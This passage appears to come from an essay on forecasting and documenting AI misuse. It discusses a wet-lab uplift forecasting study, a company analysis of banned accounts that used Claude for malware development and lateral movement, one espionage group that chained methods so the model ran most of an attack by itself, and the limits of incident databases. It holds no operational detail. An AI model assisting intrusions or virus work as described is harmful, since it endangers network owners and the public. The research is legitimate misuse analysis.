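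Forecasters made the opposite mistake when they predicted how much AI would help people with practical work, rather than how it would score on tests. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Some of the novices had only the internet, and others also had AI models from summer 2025.

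| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Novices who finished all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant. The virologists made the worst predictions even though they knew the most about the work, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. Today's models are much more capable than those in the trial, so the trial is a poor guide to how much they would help. But it shows that people can underestimate how well a model will score and still overestimate what a novice will achieve with it.

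A reviewer can allow for this by splitting the forecast:

chance of a documented use = chance that the feature crosses the use threshold × chance that someone then uses it × chance that evidence appears by the deadline

Multiplying made-up values of 90, 50 and 30 percent gives 13.5 percent. If no case appears, the company can at least use its own tests to score the first part within months. The last part requires an estimate of how well anyone is looking for cases.

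### Where evidence comes from

The company that runs a service often sees misuse first. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched what each user did with Claude to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and recorded 13,873 observations.

Data on how attackers used Claude can help people who write threat profiles. Most attackers wanted help with preparation. About 67 percent had Claude help develop malware, but only 6.5 percent used it for *lateral movement* (spreading from one computer to others inside a network). That minority had above-average risk scores. The number of methods an attacker used was a poor guide to how dangerous they were. The Chinese espionage group from September 2025 used 30, about as many as dozens of medium-risk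 users did, but it had connected them so that Claude could carry out most of an attack by itself.

Anthropic's risk score adds up points for the actor, how much the model helped, and the actual or possible impact. The share of users with a medium or higher score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise, but it could explain all of it. Suppose each half had 600 low-risk and 600 higher-risk attackers. If the company caught 240 low-risk and 120 higher-risk attackers in the first half, the higher-risk share of those caught would be 33 percent. If it caught 240 and 306 in the second half, the share would be 56 percent, even though the mix of attackers had not changed.

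Guru and colleagues also see more users asking for help operating inside networks, which suggests that the change is at least partly real. They conclude that the number of attackers using AI is also growing. But they chose these accounts because they had enough detail about them, and a sample chosen that way shows changes in the mix of attackers' activity much better than changes in the number of attackers. It also leaves out attackers Anthropic failed to detect and those who used another company's model or an open one.

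Incident databases cover more companies but are hard to use for counting incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles and uses AI to label them. Its entry *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026) covers all 832 accounts. Another entry, *AI Predicted to Drive Sophisticated Cybersecurity Threats by 2026* (2025), is based on an article that contains only predictions. A forecaster who counted entries would weigh both equally, and might count a forecast as evidence that it came true.

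Journalists can uncover what neither companies nor governments want to publish. The Israeli military's use of Google Photos in Gaza might still be secret if officers had not talked to the New York Times. The OECD's *Israeli Military's AI Facial Recognition in Gaza Leads to Civilian Detentions* lists more than 30 articles, but most repeat that newspaper's investigation. Reporters cover demonstrations of misuse as well as crimes. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024) drew on 200 media reports of both, so its total is not a count of attacks.

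Court records contain sworn evidence, but they appear years after the event, and only when the police can identify and reach a defendant. Verdicts also decide guilt, which is different from whether the predicted use happened. The fake Biden calls happened, for example, even though a jury acquitted the man behind them.

Secret use by states is the largest gap in the evidence, and even their own courts may never hear about it. The company should therefore record "no public evidence by the deadline" instead of "did not happen" and keep the forecast open for later disclosures.

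### When a warning prevents the harm

If people act on a warning and prevent the harm, the warning looks like a false alarm. RAND's question has this problem because its rules exclude attacks that are blocked before they cause disruption. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a disruptive attack at 30 percent, and a power company reads the forecast, improves its defences and stops the attack. The question resolves as "no", and the forecaster gets a worse score than someone who said 4 percent. Japan's export controls on the PlayStation 2 raise the same problem to a lesser degree.

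Recording the conditions of a forecast partly solves the problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, experts put the yearly epidemic risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4 percent with protections against misuse of the models and compulsory screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. Anyone checking later can score only the forecast whose conditions came about.

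A voice-cloning company could forecast a 30 percent chance of a documented fraud within a year if it has no consent check, and a 5 percent chance if it has one. If it adds the check and no fraud comes to light, the 5 percent forecast has a squared error of 0.0025. The company should cancel the 30 percent forecast instead of giving it an error of 0.09, because the situation it covered never arose.

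That leaves the 30 percent untested, and the company doesn't know whether the check was necessary. A log of blocked attempts would help, as would a rival's similar product without a check. If Meta never releases NameTag, nobody will learn directly how many stalkers would have used it, but other companies' face-recognition glasses would provide some evidence.

Forecasters can also abuse this reasoning by crediting precautions whenever a predicted attack doesn't happen. Brundage and colleagues warned of attacks that were likely "if adequate defenses are not developed", but they did not define "adequate", so almost any outcome would fit the forecast. A reviewer should name in advance the precaution, the date by which it must be in place, and the number of blocked attempts that would show it was needed.
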